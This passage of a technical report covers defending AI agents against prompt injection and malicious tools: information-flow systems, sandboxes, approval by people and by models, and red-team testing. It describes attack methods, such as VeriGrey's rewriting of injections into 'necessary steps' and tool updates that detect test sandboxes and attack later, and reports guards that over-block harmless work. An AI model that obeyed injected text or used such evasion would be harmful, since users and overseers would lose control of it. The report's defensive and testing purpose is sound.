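Nikolaou and colleagues explain that CaMeL uses two models. The first receives the employee's request but not the email. It writes a plan, in a restricted form of Python, to fetch the email, get a summary, and send the summary to the manager. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out the plan. To get the summary, the interpreter gives the email to the second model, which has no tools. It stores that model's answer with a record of where the answer came from and who may read it.

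The setup command never runs, because the plan contains no shell call and the model that read the email can't add one. The false address is more dangerous. If the plan takes the manager's address from the employee's request, the summary goes to the right person. But if the plan uses the second model to find the address in the email, the result is labeled as coming from an untrusted source, and a rule that requires a trusted recipient blocks the call to the sending tool.

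FIDES has no fixed plan, so its main model chooses one step at a time:

1. The model calls the tool that reads the email. FIDES stores the untrusted text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
2. The model asks an isolated model to summarise the variable. FIDES puts the summary in a second variable, also labelled untrusted.
3. The model calls the sending tool with the manager's address and the name of the second variable. The rule for this tool requires a trusted recipient but accepts an untrusted message body, so the call goes ahead.

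The main model can also open the variable and read the email directly. FIDES then treats the conversation as untrusted and blocks the shell call if the model tries to run the setup command.

Neither system guarantees an accurate summary. The stranger could get the isolated model to write an empty or false one, and the manager might act on it.

Tasks that depend on the content of the email are harder. If the employee had asked the assistant to add a calendar event whenever an email requests a meeting, the main model's action would depend on whether this email does. FIDES can restrict the isolated model's answer to yes or no. The operator may let the main model act on that answer because a yes or no cannot contain an instruction, though a stranger could still cause a false calendar entry.

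### What information-flow control costs

With its rules switched on, FIDES stopped all 152 injections that had worked against the unprotected agent. A basic agent with the same labels and rules also stopped them all, but FIDES without the rules let 21 through. The rules therefore provided the security, and the variables let the agent complete more tasks under them. The table shows the share of tasks each version completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack.

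| AgentDojo tasks | No protection | Basic agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

On average, FIDES's task completion rate was about 8 percentage points higher than that of the basic agent with rules, and 16 points higher with o1, a stronger model. Some of the remaining losses were intentional, since many banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules are meant to prevent.

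The result of zero successful attacks slightly overstates how well FIDES would protect an agent in practice. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, so the labels covered every attack in the test. A company has to decide which fields an outsider can write to, and may miss one. FIDES also doesn't hide the sequence of tool calls, so an observer might infer something about private data from it.

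CaMeL's early results were similar. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, cite a completion rate of 67% on AgentDojo. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, it completed 49 of 97 tasks. In 22 of the others, both CaMeL and their extension of it allowed a plan that failed to do what the user had asked. Better models should reduce such failures. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls the loss in task completion "comparatively modest", based on AgentDojo tests in which CaMeL was much more secure than several other defences, including Spotlighting.

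*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports less encouraging results from a newer test. It used newly generated attacks because a recent model resisted all the selected AgentDojo attacks without any defence. The new attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence and 2.5% with CaMeL, the lowest rate of any defence tested, but CaMeL completed only 27.5% of the tasks. PromptArmor, an input filter, let through 7.5% of attacks and completed 90% of the tasks. The published rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 cases, so CaMeL's 2.5% may represent a single successful attack.

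The difference between 2.5% and 7.5% could be worth losing many tasks if the agent has a shell, but probably not if it only drafts replies.

*CapLite* (2026) applies a similar approach to small models, which are poor at writing plans as code. Its Mediator component checks where each call's arguments came from. The full system completed only 25.6% of harmless tasks. Removing the Mediator raised that figure by 5.6 percentage points but let 106 of 7,432 attacks succeed.

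*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to recover some of the work lost when a rule blocks a call. The system looks for a permitted way to continue, such as completing a missing earlier step or getting approval for that one call. The agent can also read untrusted material in a disposable branch of the conversation, which returns only a value from a fixed list. This keeps the main conversation trusted, although an attacker may be able to influence which value comes back.

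Before a tool call runs, APPA also checks what the call will do with data that hasn't been read yet. In the tests, one tool read a confidential ledger and emailed it in a single call. Checking only the conversation's label before that call would have found nothing confidential, so APPA also includes the label of the data the tool will read.

In the researchers' own tests, no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs, and utility, the measure of useful work, was between 64.2% and 91%. These figures are better than CaMeL's, but they come from different tasks, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

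Information-flow control suits agents that do office work better than agents that write code. Joos and Pradel point out that CaMeL fixes its plan in advance, while a coding agent has to change its plan when a test fails. The agent must react to the test's output to do its job, even though that output may come from untrusted code.

### Approval by a person

When the rules can't decide, the client can ask a person, who may know that the company is expecting a new price list or that the sales manager hasn't changed address. But people who receive many requests get tired of reading them. If an assistant asks for approval 200 times a day and an attack occurs once every 30 days, the employee sees 5,999 harmless requests for every harmful one, and is likely to be approving requests by habit when the harmful one arrives.

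Tallam and Miller suggest asking the user for approval less often. Reading non-sensitive data needs no approval, a change within the user's own files needs a quick confirmation if outside data influenced it, and an irreversible or external action needs stronger authentication. This saves the user's attention for the requests that matter, provided the tools are sorted correctly. For example, a tool that moves files might be classed as minor, even though moving a file into a startup folder can cause it to run automatically.

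An approval request should show the exact command, its arguments and the source of the data behind them. The agent's own description is a poor substitute, because the agent may have read the attacker's explanation of why the command is necessary. In APPA, an approval covers only the exact call the person or other authority reviewed. A changed argument or a second attempt needs a new approval, so an attacker can't get a harmless call approved and then alter it.

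### Approval by a model

A model isn't subject to fatigue and can answer at any hour. But, like a model used as an input filter, it may process the same tainted email as the agent and be manipulated too.

Bhattarai and Vu argue that no judge of this kind can offer a guarantee, because if it relies only on the content of a mixed stream of text, some text will make it treat an outsider's words as a trusted instruction. They only sketch a proof, and they conclude that an attack has a nonzero chance of success without estimating that chance. A judge that is right most of the time can still be useful, but it shouldn't be the only defense against a stranger's email triggering shell commands.

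The designer can hide the email from the judge and show it only the user's request and the proposed call. This removes the most direct way to influence the judge, but also some of the information it needs to decide well. Hiding the email doesn't help against a malicious tool, because the call to it looks normal. Joos and Pradel tested Drift, which uses a model to check whether each call fits the agent's plan, and it missed every attack that used a malicious tool. They also had Llama Guard, a safety classifier, judge each call. It stopped most attacks, but only by refusing so many harmless calls that the agent could hardly finish anything.

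AI Now found that the existing safeguards in popular agents from Anthropic and OpenAI did not stop an attacker from running code. It advises against using any agent that reads untrusted data if the agent can run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems, or if unchecked automated processes or safety-critical decisions depend on the agent's output. It doesn't accept human approval as a remedy where people work under time pressure, and it considers such agents unfit for national security and other safety-critical uses.

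An office can meet the first of these conditions by removing the agent's shell. Most coding agents need a shell, so following AI Now's advice would mean not using them on outside code. A company that rejects the advice for ordinary programming still has reason to limit the damage from a mistaken approval.

### Isolating files, network and credentials

A sandbox sets those limits in the operating system. It applies to whatever runs inside it, including a tool's hidden code, and doesn't depend on anyone recognising an attack. Gore used a sandbox called nono, whose restrictions can't be loosened during a session. Any program the agent starts inherits these restrictions and passes them on to the programs it starts. Without inheritance, an attacker could escape the limits by having the shell launch a script.

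File permissions should control reading and writing separately. An agent may need to read a system library but has no reason to change it. The agent's own settings, its list of approved tools and any folder from which the computer starts programs should be read-only or inaccessible to the agent.

Network limits usually block every connection except those to approved destinations. Joos and Pradel explain that checking the destination alone may not be enough, because at the operating-system level, installing a package and uploading stolen files can both look like an encrypted connection to some address. A proxy, a program that all traffic has to pass through, can examine the full web address and content of each request.

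The easiest way to protect credentials is to keep them out of the sandbox. For example, a separate program can hold the mailbox password and accept only requests to read new mail or reply to a message. Code running in the sandbox could misuse those two functions, but couldn't copy the password and log in from elsewhere.

A sandbox doesn't prevent remote code execution, since the attacker's code still runs inside it. It also doesn't prevent misuse of the actions it permits. As Tallam and Miller note, an agent that is allowed to send mail can send private data in a plausible message. An agent can also escape the sandbox's restrictions if it can write a script that an automated build later runs outside the sandbox.

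Gore's tests show that developers can add a sandbox and tool restrictions to Claude Code and Codex and distribute similar protections with a single install command. His 23 tests checked only whether each control worked at a basic level, so they provide little evidence of how well a sandbox would withstand a determined attacker.

### AgentBouncer

A fixed sandbox has the same problem as other fixed rules, because an action that one programming task needs may be an attack in another. AgentBouncer tries to solve this by having a model judge the actions that the fixed rules don't cover. It works on system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the core of the operating system, for instance to open a file or start another program. Each request goes through these steps:

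1. The operating system pauses the request and passes it to AgentBouncer before anything happens.
2. AgentBouncer looks for an earlier decision on the same request, then checks a list of 60 standing permissions for common actions, such as running system programs. It also checks any broader permissions that the judging model has granted during the task.
3. If nothing matches, the model judges whether the request is safe and whether the task needs it. It refuses anything unsafe. The less necessary a request seems, the surer the model has to be that it is safe.
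4. The operating system carries out the request or returns a permission error, and the agent receives an explanation of any refusal by the model.

The judging model receives the user's task, the tool call, the agent's stated reason for the call and the request itself. It doesn't receive tool output, where an attacker could easily plant text meant for it. Network requests go through a proxy, and the model judges them the same way.

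In one test, a malicious tool checked a code change as advertised and then tried to delete a system password file. AgentBouncer blocked the deletion and let the rest of the tool run. AgentSentinel, an earlier system that watches events and stops harmful programs, detected the attack only after the file was deleted.

Joos and Pradel combined each of 85 attack goals with four routes: an injection in the task description, a malicious tool, a malicious script on the machine and a poisoned repository. They ran the resulting 340 attacks during real programming tasks, with GPT-5.6 Luna as both agent and judge.

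| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Harmless tool calls that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.41% | 71.47% | – |
| AgentSpec | 28.82% | 63.53% | 25.87% |
| Llama Guard on each call | 11.47% | 1.18% | 71.57% |
| Drift | 83.53% | 67.06% | 1.04% |
| AgentSentinel | 33.82% | 76.47% | 2.48% |
| AgentBouncer without the judging model | 0% | 8.24% | 13.91% |
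| AgentBouncer | 10.59% | 72.94% | 0.25% |

Only 85 tasks had no attack, so differences of a few points in completion could be due to chance. The large differences are more informative. AgentBouncer's standing permissions alone stopped every attack but also stopped the agent from saving its work. Adding the judging model made the agent useful again but let 36 attacks through.

Most of those 36 involved requests that didn't look harmful by themselves, such as reading a sensitive file. Some matter more for remote code execution. In five of 20 attempts, an attacker added malicious code to a file that the shell runs when it starts. The judge could see that the agent was trying to write to the file but not what it would write. Two other attacks succeeded because AgentBouncer had stored a permission earlier, and in one of them the judge had extended that permission to far too large a folder.

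Attacks succeeded 14.12% of the time on the two routes that put text in the task description, which the judge reads, and 7.06% on the other two. Joos and Pradel attribute this difference mostly to attacks whose harm wasn't clear, but it would also be expected if the tainted text influenced the judge. The paper describes no attack designed to fool the judge, so the overall success rate of 10.59% may be too low for an attacker who knows about the judge.

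A task produced 28,167 decisions on average, of which only 7.8 went to the model. No person could approve every system call, and even eight interruptions per task would soon become tiresome. The model's decisions cost less than half a cent per task, but the average time rose from 60 to 108 seconds. That delay is acceptable for a programming job running in the background, but less so for someone waiting at the screen.

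### Why layers do not simply multiply

A company that uses several of these measures may be tempted to multiply their miss rates. Suppose that an input filter and a judging model each miss 10% of attacks. The share that gets past both is:

share missed by the filter × share of those that the judge also misses

If the filter and the judge each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, 1% of attacks get past both (0.10 × 0.10). If they miss the same attacks, 10% get past both, and the judge adds no protection. If the judge catches half of what the filter missed, 5% get past both.

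Testing each check separately can't show whether they miss the same attacks. To find out, the company has to run the attacks that got past the first check against the second. A filter and a judge that read the same email are likely to share some mistakes, particularly if they use similar models. A sandbox fails for other reasons, such as allowing access to too many folders, so either one is better paired with a sandbox than with the other. Two fixed controls can also share a mistake. If an administrator allows the same unsafe destination in the sandbox and in the rules on tool calls, a leak to that destination will pass both.

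*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) simulated adding filters and warnings to a set of fixed rules. The additions reduced the success rate of a single disguised injection to 0.3%. But when the simulation assumed that the attacker already controlled the model, 23.1% of attacks succeeded with or without them, because filters and warnings only try to prevent that takeover. They also reduced the completion of harmless tasks by 4.5%. The exact rates depend on the simulation's assumptions, but the benefit of an extra layer clearly depends on which defenses have already failed.

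### What the office assistant loses

The office assistant's job is predictable, so fixed limits are practical. Joos and Pradel say that a fixed policy may be enough for work with a known pattern, and the company doesn't need a model to judge system calls just to file attachments.

The company first replaces the shell with a tool that can add a file to a customer's folder. The tool cannot overwrite existing files, accepts only document formats and rejects any file path outside the customer folders. This closes the four attack paths that needed the shell.

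An isolated model reads each message and assigns it one of four categories: a question about opening hours, a document to file, a meeting request, or something else. The main model receives only the category, not the message. The assistant answers common questions with replies that staff wrote in advance, and sends them only to the address the message came from. Messages in the last category wait for an employee.

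The converter runs in its own sandbox, with one attachment and no access to the network, credentials or shared files. The company starts a fresh copy for every attachment so that hidden code can't carry text from one customer's document to another's. A malicious update or malformed file could still run code in the sandbox. That code could read or falsify the attachment, but it could only leak the contents through the text the converter returns.

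| Task | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| Answering common questions | Continues, with prepared replies |
| Filing a new document | Continues, if the format is on the list |
| Adding a meeting to the calendar | Continues, but a stranger can still cause a false entry |
| Answering an unusual question | Waits for an employee |
| Replacing a shared file, such as the price list | Waits for an employee to approve the exact change |
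| Renaming or moving existing files | Returns to the staff |
| Following instructions inside an attachment | Stops |
| Unpacking archives or running scripts | Stops |

The assistant will therefore get less done overnight, and the staff will start each morning with a queue of requests. If the queue grows too long, someone will probably suggest restoring the assistant's shell access. A safer response is to build a narrow tool, with its own rules, for the most common request in the queue. Archives, for example, could go to a program that unpacks them in a sandbox and returns only documents.

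## Testing whether the defences work

As designed, the office assistant's new limits close or contain all six of its paths, but an administrator may have mistyped a folder name or left the converter's updater on. The company can test the limits by attacking a copy of the assistant on a machine where a successful attack does no harm.

### What counts as a successful attack

An attack can complete some of its steps and still fail. The attacker's text may reach the model, the model may write a reply that complies with it, and the model may request a harmful call that the client then refuses. A test for remote code execution should count an attack as successful only when unauthorised code has run.

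The result of a test depends on whether it counts attacks that got only partway. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) covers 14,560 attack runs against DeepSeek's agent client. The attack fully succeeded in 5.6% of them. In another 21.6%, the outside text reached the model but the record did not show even partial success. Two judging methods gave similar rates of full success (5.6% and 5.3%), but one put partial compliance at 2.0% and the other at 7.3%.

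Many researchers have a language model read the record of each run and decide whether the attack worked. Such a judge can report too few successes or too many. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used both a judge and a program that searched the container where the agent had worked for evidence such as stolen files or changed credentials. For GPT-5.4, the judge reported success in 12.6% of runs and the program in 19.6%. Across all 19 models, the judge's average was 19.6% and the program's was 15.4%.

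The office can use a marker, a harmless program that only records a random code, which changes with each run. If the code appears, the program ran. Kan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Injection*, used similar evidence. For example, they counted an attack meant to place an order as successful only if the receiving service held an order with that run's identifier. They did not accept the model's output as proof that it had placed one.

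A test also needs to define the attacker's goal carefully. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriGrey*, tried to make the coding agent Gemini CLI install a scheduled job that would download and run a program. In one run, the agent downloaded and ran the program but never installed the job, so they counted the attack as a failure, although a defender concerned with remote code execution would count it as a successful attack.

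The tester should record leaked data separately from code execution, and note where the marker ran. A marker that runs inside the converter's sandbox shows that code got into the sandbox, while one that runs elsewhere on the server shows that the sandbox failed or that the attack bypassed it.

### Ordinary work, false blocks and delay

An assistant that refuses every request would pass any test that counted only attacks. *CT0* (2026) reports a guard that cut successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64, but also cut completed ordinary tasks from 23 to 13 out of 32. With another guard in the same test, only 2 attacks succeeded and the assistant completed 22 tasks, so the first guard's task losses were avoidable.

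A single rule can also make an agent less useful. In a banking test in *aiAuthZ* (2026), a strict list of permitted actions blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and task completion fell from 100% to 80%. The models had resisted every attack without the list.

The office should therefore run the same ordinary messages with the controls on and off. It should count the tasks completed correctly and the legitimate requests blocked or held for an employee, and measure the time taken. Kan and colleagues' method of running a tool in isolation and watching its behaviour took 113 seconds on average, while a model's review of the code took 18 seconds. Either delay is acceptable once per update, but not before every call.

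Tests should count broken runs separately. In INFUSE, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate according to the judge, 3.2%, because a spending limit cut its runs short. Nguyen and colleagues warn against interpreting this low rate as resistance to attack. *PACE* (2026) reports the rate of technical failures separately and removes a result from its main table if more than 5% of the runs failed.

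### Building the test

The company copies the assistant to a virtual machine with invented mail, files and passwords, and no connection to the office network or the internet. A separate recorder receives the markers' codes. Before each run, the tester restores a saved snapshot of the machine, as *HAVE* (2026) recommends, so that a file left by one attack can't help the next.

Two checks make a result with no successful attacks meaningful. The tester first runs some attacks with the controls off to confirm that the marker works, then checks in each real run that the assistant read the planted text. *GRAD* (2026) reports the second check for 70 attacks on an agent using DeepSeek Flash. All 70 reached the agent and one succeeded, so the low success rate wasn't due to undelivered messages.

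To test the content path, the tester plants requests to run the marker in emails, calendar events and attachments. Some should look like ordinary office instructions. The same text should also go into a tool definition, because models can react very differently to it there. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with identical text in tool results and tool descriptions. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through results and 74.6% through descriptions. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 54.9% and 6.8%. In 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models, the model that was more vulnerable through results was less vulnerable through descriptions.

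The tester should also replace the model with a simple script that sends forbidden requests to the client, such as a shell command or a file path outside the customer folders. This simulates a model that the attacker fully controls. If the client refuses every request, that result will still hold when the company changes models.

For the tool path, the tester makes a copy of the converter that also runs the marker. The client should refuse this copy if it arrives with a bad signature, as an update that keeps the old version number, or from a repository that returns a snapshot other than the pinned one, as in Plugin4Shell. The client should also refuse to start the converter if somebody has edited its installed files.

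Next, the tester approves the altered copy to test the sandbox. The marker will now run, but it should be unable to contact the recorder, read the shared files or find a password. Since it can't report over the network, it also writes its code to a temporary file in the sandbox, and the tester reads that file from outside.

Updates deserve this much attention because the agent's visible work shows so little sign of an attack. Kan and colleagues got a harmless text-cleaning tool approved in seven clients, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, and then loaded a malicious update. The attack succeeded in 100.0% of 2,100 tasks, while the agent still returned correctly cleaned text in 99.6%. They loaded the update themselves through each client's normal mechanism, so the result doesn't measure how well pinning works, but they note that pinning the approved version would have stopped the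 update.

The researchers also tested ways of checking whether an update was malicious. A model reviewing the code rejected 98.3% of the malicious updates when the code was readable. When the researchers disguised the code, attacks succeeded in 85.0% of tasks despite the review. Running the tools in isolation exposed the malicious behaviour in all 30 trials, with no false alarms in 30 trials of harmless tools. But another malicious version detected the test sandbox from its user settings, did nothing malicious there and attacked during normal use.

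The office should therefore also test versions of its altered converter that wait before doing anything malicious. *MCPShield* (2026) describes a test server that behaves normally at first and switches to malicious tools between the 5th and 15th call, so a tester who stopped after three conversions would approve it.

Tests also need to run long enough for unattended triggers to fire. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources and found that attackers often plant something at one time and place and activate it at another. For example, a file written during the evening mail check might run only when the server restarts. Some test runs should last a whole night, with nobody present, and include several mail checks, a restart and the time when the updater used to run.

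### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed test uses the same attacks every time, so it is easy to repeat and useful for detecting when a change has broken something. An adaptive test changes the attacks in response to the defence, as Nasr and colleagues did when they broke 12 published defences.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared existing and new hijacking attacks on an agent using the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks on some of the agent's tasks and tried them on others, where the best one succeeded 81% of the time.

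VeriGrey automates this kind of search. It borrows from fuzzing, a method of testing software by feeding it many altered inputs and keeping those that make the program do something new. VeriGrey works as follows:

1. It starts with a simple injected message for each of the attacker's goals and runs the agent on an ordinary task.
2. It records which tools the agent called, with what arguments and in what order.
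3. A language model rewrites a failed message, using that record to work out what went wrong. The rewrite presents the attacker's goal as a necessary step in the user's task.
4. If the new message achieves the goal, VeriGrey saves it as a vulnerability. If it fails but produces a new sequence of tool calls, VeriGrey keeps it for further rewriting.
5. It repeats this until it has achieved every goal or used up its runs, with more rewrites for messages that led to new tools or new combinations.

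The researchers compared VeriGrey with a simpler search that also rewrote messages but ignored the tool calls and didn't try to connect the two tasks. On AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks, each search had up to 100 runs per user task. With GPT-4.1, the simpler search achieved 37.7% of the attacker's goals and VeriGrey achieved 70.7%. The gains were smaller for Gemini 2.5 Flash (36.8% to 47.4%) and Qwen3 235B (67.6% to 81.7%).

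VeriGrey's success rate with GPT-4.1 fell to 59.6% without the feedback from tool calls and to 44.0% without the connection to the user's task. The feedback mattered most for the hardest goals, where removing it cut the success rate from 43.3% to 21.6%.

The choice of search also changed which defences looked useful. The next table covers about a third of the tasks, again with GPT-4.1.

| Defence | Goals achieved by the simpler search | Goals achieved by VeriGrey | Ordinary tasks completed without an attack |
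|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 69.7% | 85.0% |
| Repeating the user's request | 17.4% | 65.2% | 86.5% |
| Delimiters | 36.4% | 67.6% | 81.0% |
| Injection detector | 5.2% | 21.6% | 50.4% |
| Removing tools the task doesn't need | 12.8% | 17.4% | 81.7% |

Repeating the user's request hardly helped against VeriGrey, but it could seem almost as effective as removing tools to someone who ran only the simpler search. The detector stopped many attacks but also blocked a large share of ordinary work.

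These percentages are the share of goals achieved at least once in about 11 runs per goal on average, so they aren't comparable with single-attempt success rates. VeriGrey also had access to the user's task. An outside attacker would have to guess it, though it isn't hard to guess that an office assistant files attachments.

The researchers also attacked Gemini CLI in disposable containers, with all its actions allowed. VeriGrey achieved nine of ten goals, while the simpler search achieved six. In another test, they ran ten malicious skills from the ClawHub registry in the OpenClaw assistant. Only one worked in its original form. After VeriGrey rewrote them, all ten worked with Kimi K2.5, nine with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight with GPT-5.2. A company that tested only the originals would have greatly overestimated its protection.

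A small company may not be able to run such a search, but it can reuse other people's attacks. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models and successfully attacked every model at least once. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models were especially likely to work on weaker ones, so they are the best ones to start with.

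### What the benchmarks leave out

AgentDojo is the most common benchmark in this field, but it mainly measures whether an agent follows injected instructions. The original benchmark has no goal that involves running a program.

CAISI extended *AgentDojo* to test for remote code execution. It gave the agent a command line in a container and set the attacker the goal of making the agent download and run a program from an untrusted address. Inspect Evals' version of *AgentDojo* includes this extension as Workspace Plus, but only one of its 15 attack goals needs the command line. The package doesn't include the stronger attacks that CAISI and the UK institute developed.

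AgentDojo's standard attack is also becoming too easy to resist. It never succeeded against either of the two 2026 models in the *aiAuthZ* test, even without any defence. When a defence is tested on such a model, a result of zero successful attacks may not be due to the defence. *AutoDojo* (2026) makes the test somewhat harder by generating new attacks for the same tasks. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro with the PIGuard detector, the standard attack never succeeded, but AutoDojo's attacks succeeded 8.2% of the time. The detector also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 89.5% to 54.4%.

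Other benchmarks come closer to the event the office cares about.

| Benchmark | How the attack arrives | Evidence of success | Recent result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Text in tool results | Final state of simulated accounts | 1 of 70 attacks on a DeepSeek Flash agent (*GRAD*) | Malicious tools and, without the extension, running programs |
| INFUSE | Text in files, settings, archives and terminal output | Physical evidence in a container, plus a judging model | 15.4% average across 19 models, by physical evidence | Malicious code inside tools, and tool updates |
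| ETUDE (Kan and colleagues) | A malicious update to an approved tool | Records from a receiver, a service or a file | 100.0% across seven clients | Pinned tools, and text from mail or web pages |

INFUSE gives agents a real shell and includes goals such as creating administrator accounts and installing backdoors. Its overall score combines these with other goals, such as data theft, so an assessor should ask for the results by goal. CAISI found the same problem in its tests, where an average success rate of 57% across five attack goals hid the fact that running a malicious script was one of the easier goals and one of the most harmful.

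*MCP-ITP* (2026) describes MCPTox, a benchmark with 1,497 malicious cases built on 45 real MCP servers. MCPTox tests whether malicious instructions in a tool's description mislead the agent, not whether the tool's code is malicious. *SABER* (2026) judges coding agents by the actions they carry out and the lasting changes they make in a container, but it also covers unsafe behaviour that doesn't involve an outside attacker.

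Scores from different benchmarks shouldn't be averaged, because each benchmark defines success in its own way. Even two versions of the same benchmark can produce different scores. AgentDojo's public leaderboard lists an attack success rate of 47.7% against GPT-4o, while the Inspect Evals version produced 31.4% with the same type of attack.

### What zero successes can show

Suppose that the true chance of a successful attack is p, and that each run is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no successes in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5% and solve for p. For 153 runs, the number in the germline execution experiment:

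(1 − p)¹⁵³ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/153) ≈ 0.019, or about 2%

An upper limit of 2% at 95% confidence means that if the true rate were above 2%, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same limit.

Papers that use another method report slightly higher limits. *Learning to Inject* (2026) gives a limit of 2.60% for no successes in 144 runs, while the formula above would give 2.1%. The paper uses a Wilson interval, which allows for error in both directions.

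The upper limit depends more on whether the runs are independent than on the choice of formula. The 153 runs consisted of 51 attack cases, each run three times. If all three runs of a case always had the same result, the experiment would contain only 51 independent observations, and the upper limit would rise to 5.7%. *GRAD* likewise warns that several attacks on one user task are not independent tasks.

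Conditions can also vary between sessions. *The Framing Gap* (2026) reports that the same model and settings gave 51 successes in 160 runs (32%) in one session and 64 in 160 (40%) in another. A confidence interval covers only chance variation between runs under the same conditions.

The office needs 299 independent runs without a successful attack to support a claim that the true success rate is below 1%, and 2,995 to support a claim that it is below 0.1%. Neither result would cover attacks that weren't in the sample. CAISI could have repeated its old attacks thousands of times and obtained a very precise estimate near 11% without learning that a new attack would succeed 81% of the time.

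Fixed controls need varied tests rather than repeated ones. If the client correctly rejects a file with the wrong hash, trying the same file 299 times adds almost nothing. The tester learns more by trying different ways round the check, such as changing the file after the client has checked it, and the control fails if any of these works.

### When the office assistant passes

A test result applies to the system that the company tested. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends reporting the versions of the model and client, the permissions and the exact trust boundary with any security claim. INFUSE shows why the client should be reported. Its researchers repeated 456 successful attacks with the same models in Claude Code or Codex, and only 102 worked. This doesn't prove that those clients are safer, because the researchers had selected attacks that worked elsewhere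 and didn't adapt them to the new clients.

The company should set its pass marks before testing, so that nobody lowers them to fit the result. The figures below for ordinary work are examples. If any security control fails, the assistant shouldn't run unattended until somebody has fixed the cause and repeated the test. The company should retest after any of the events in the table, and also when someone publishes a new attack on any part of the system.

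| Control | Evidence required to pass | Fails if | Retest after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool that runs commands | A script in place of the model requests the shell and every other removed tool, and the client refuses | One request runs the marker | A new client version or any new tool |
| Limited filing tool | The tool rejects paths outside the customer folders, existing file names and formats that aren't documents | One file lands elsewhere or replaces another | A new tool version or a change to the folders |
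| Isolated reading of mail, events and attachments | The assistant reads 299 different attacks, some adapted to its defences, and the main model receives only the four categories | The marker runs, or any message text reaches the main model | A new model, new instructions to the model or a new source of content |
| Pinned converter | The client refuses altered packages, wrong snapshots and edited files before any of their code runs | The marker runs once | A new client or converter version, or a change of download source |
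| Approved definition and provider | The client refuses a definition that changes during a session, and never sends a call to a second server's tool of the same name | The model receives the changed definition, or a call reaches the wrong server | A new client version, definition or MCP server |
| Converter sandbox | A deliberately approved test copy runs the marker, but can't reach the network, shared files, passwords or the next attachment | The marker reaches any of these | An operating system update or a change to the sandbox's settings |
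| Unattended operation | Logs from a full night, including a restart, contain only expected programs, and no update installs itself | An unexpected program starts | A new schedule, trigger or background service |
| Ordinary work | The assistant correctly completes 95 of 100 typical requests that it should handle, wrongly holds no more than 5, and finishes each mail check within 15 minutes | It misses any of these marks | Any change listed above, or a rise in the number of held requests |
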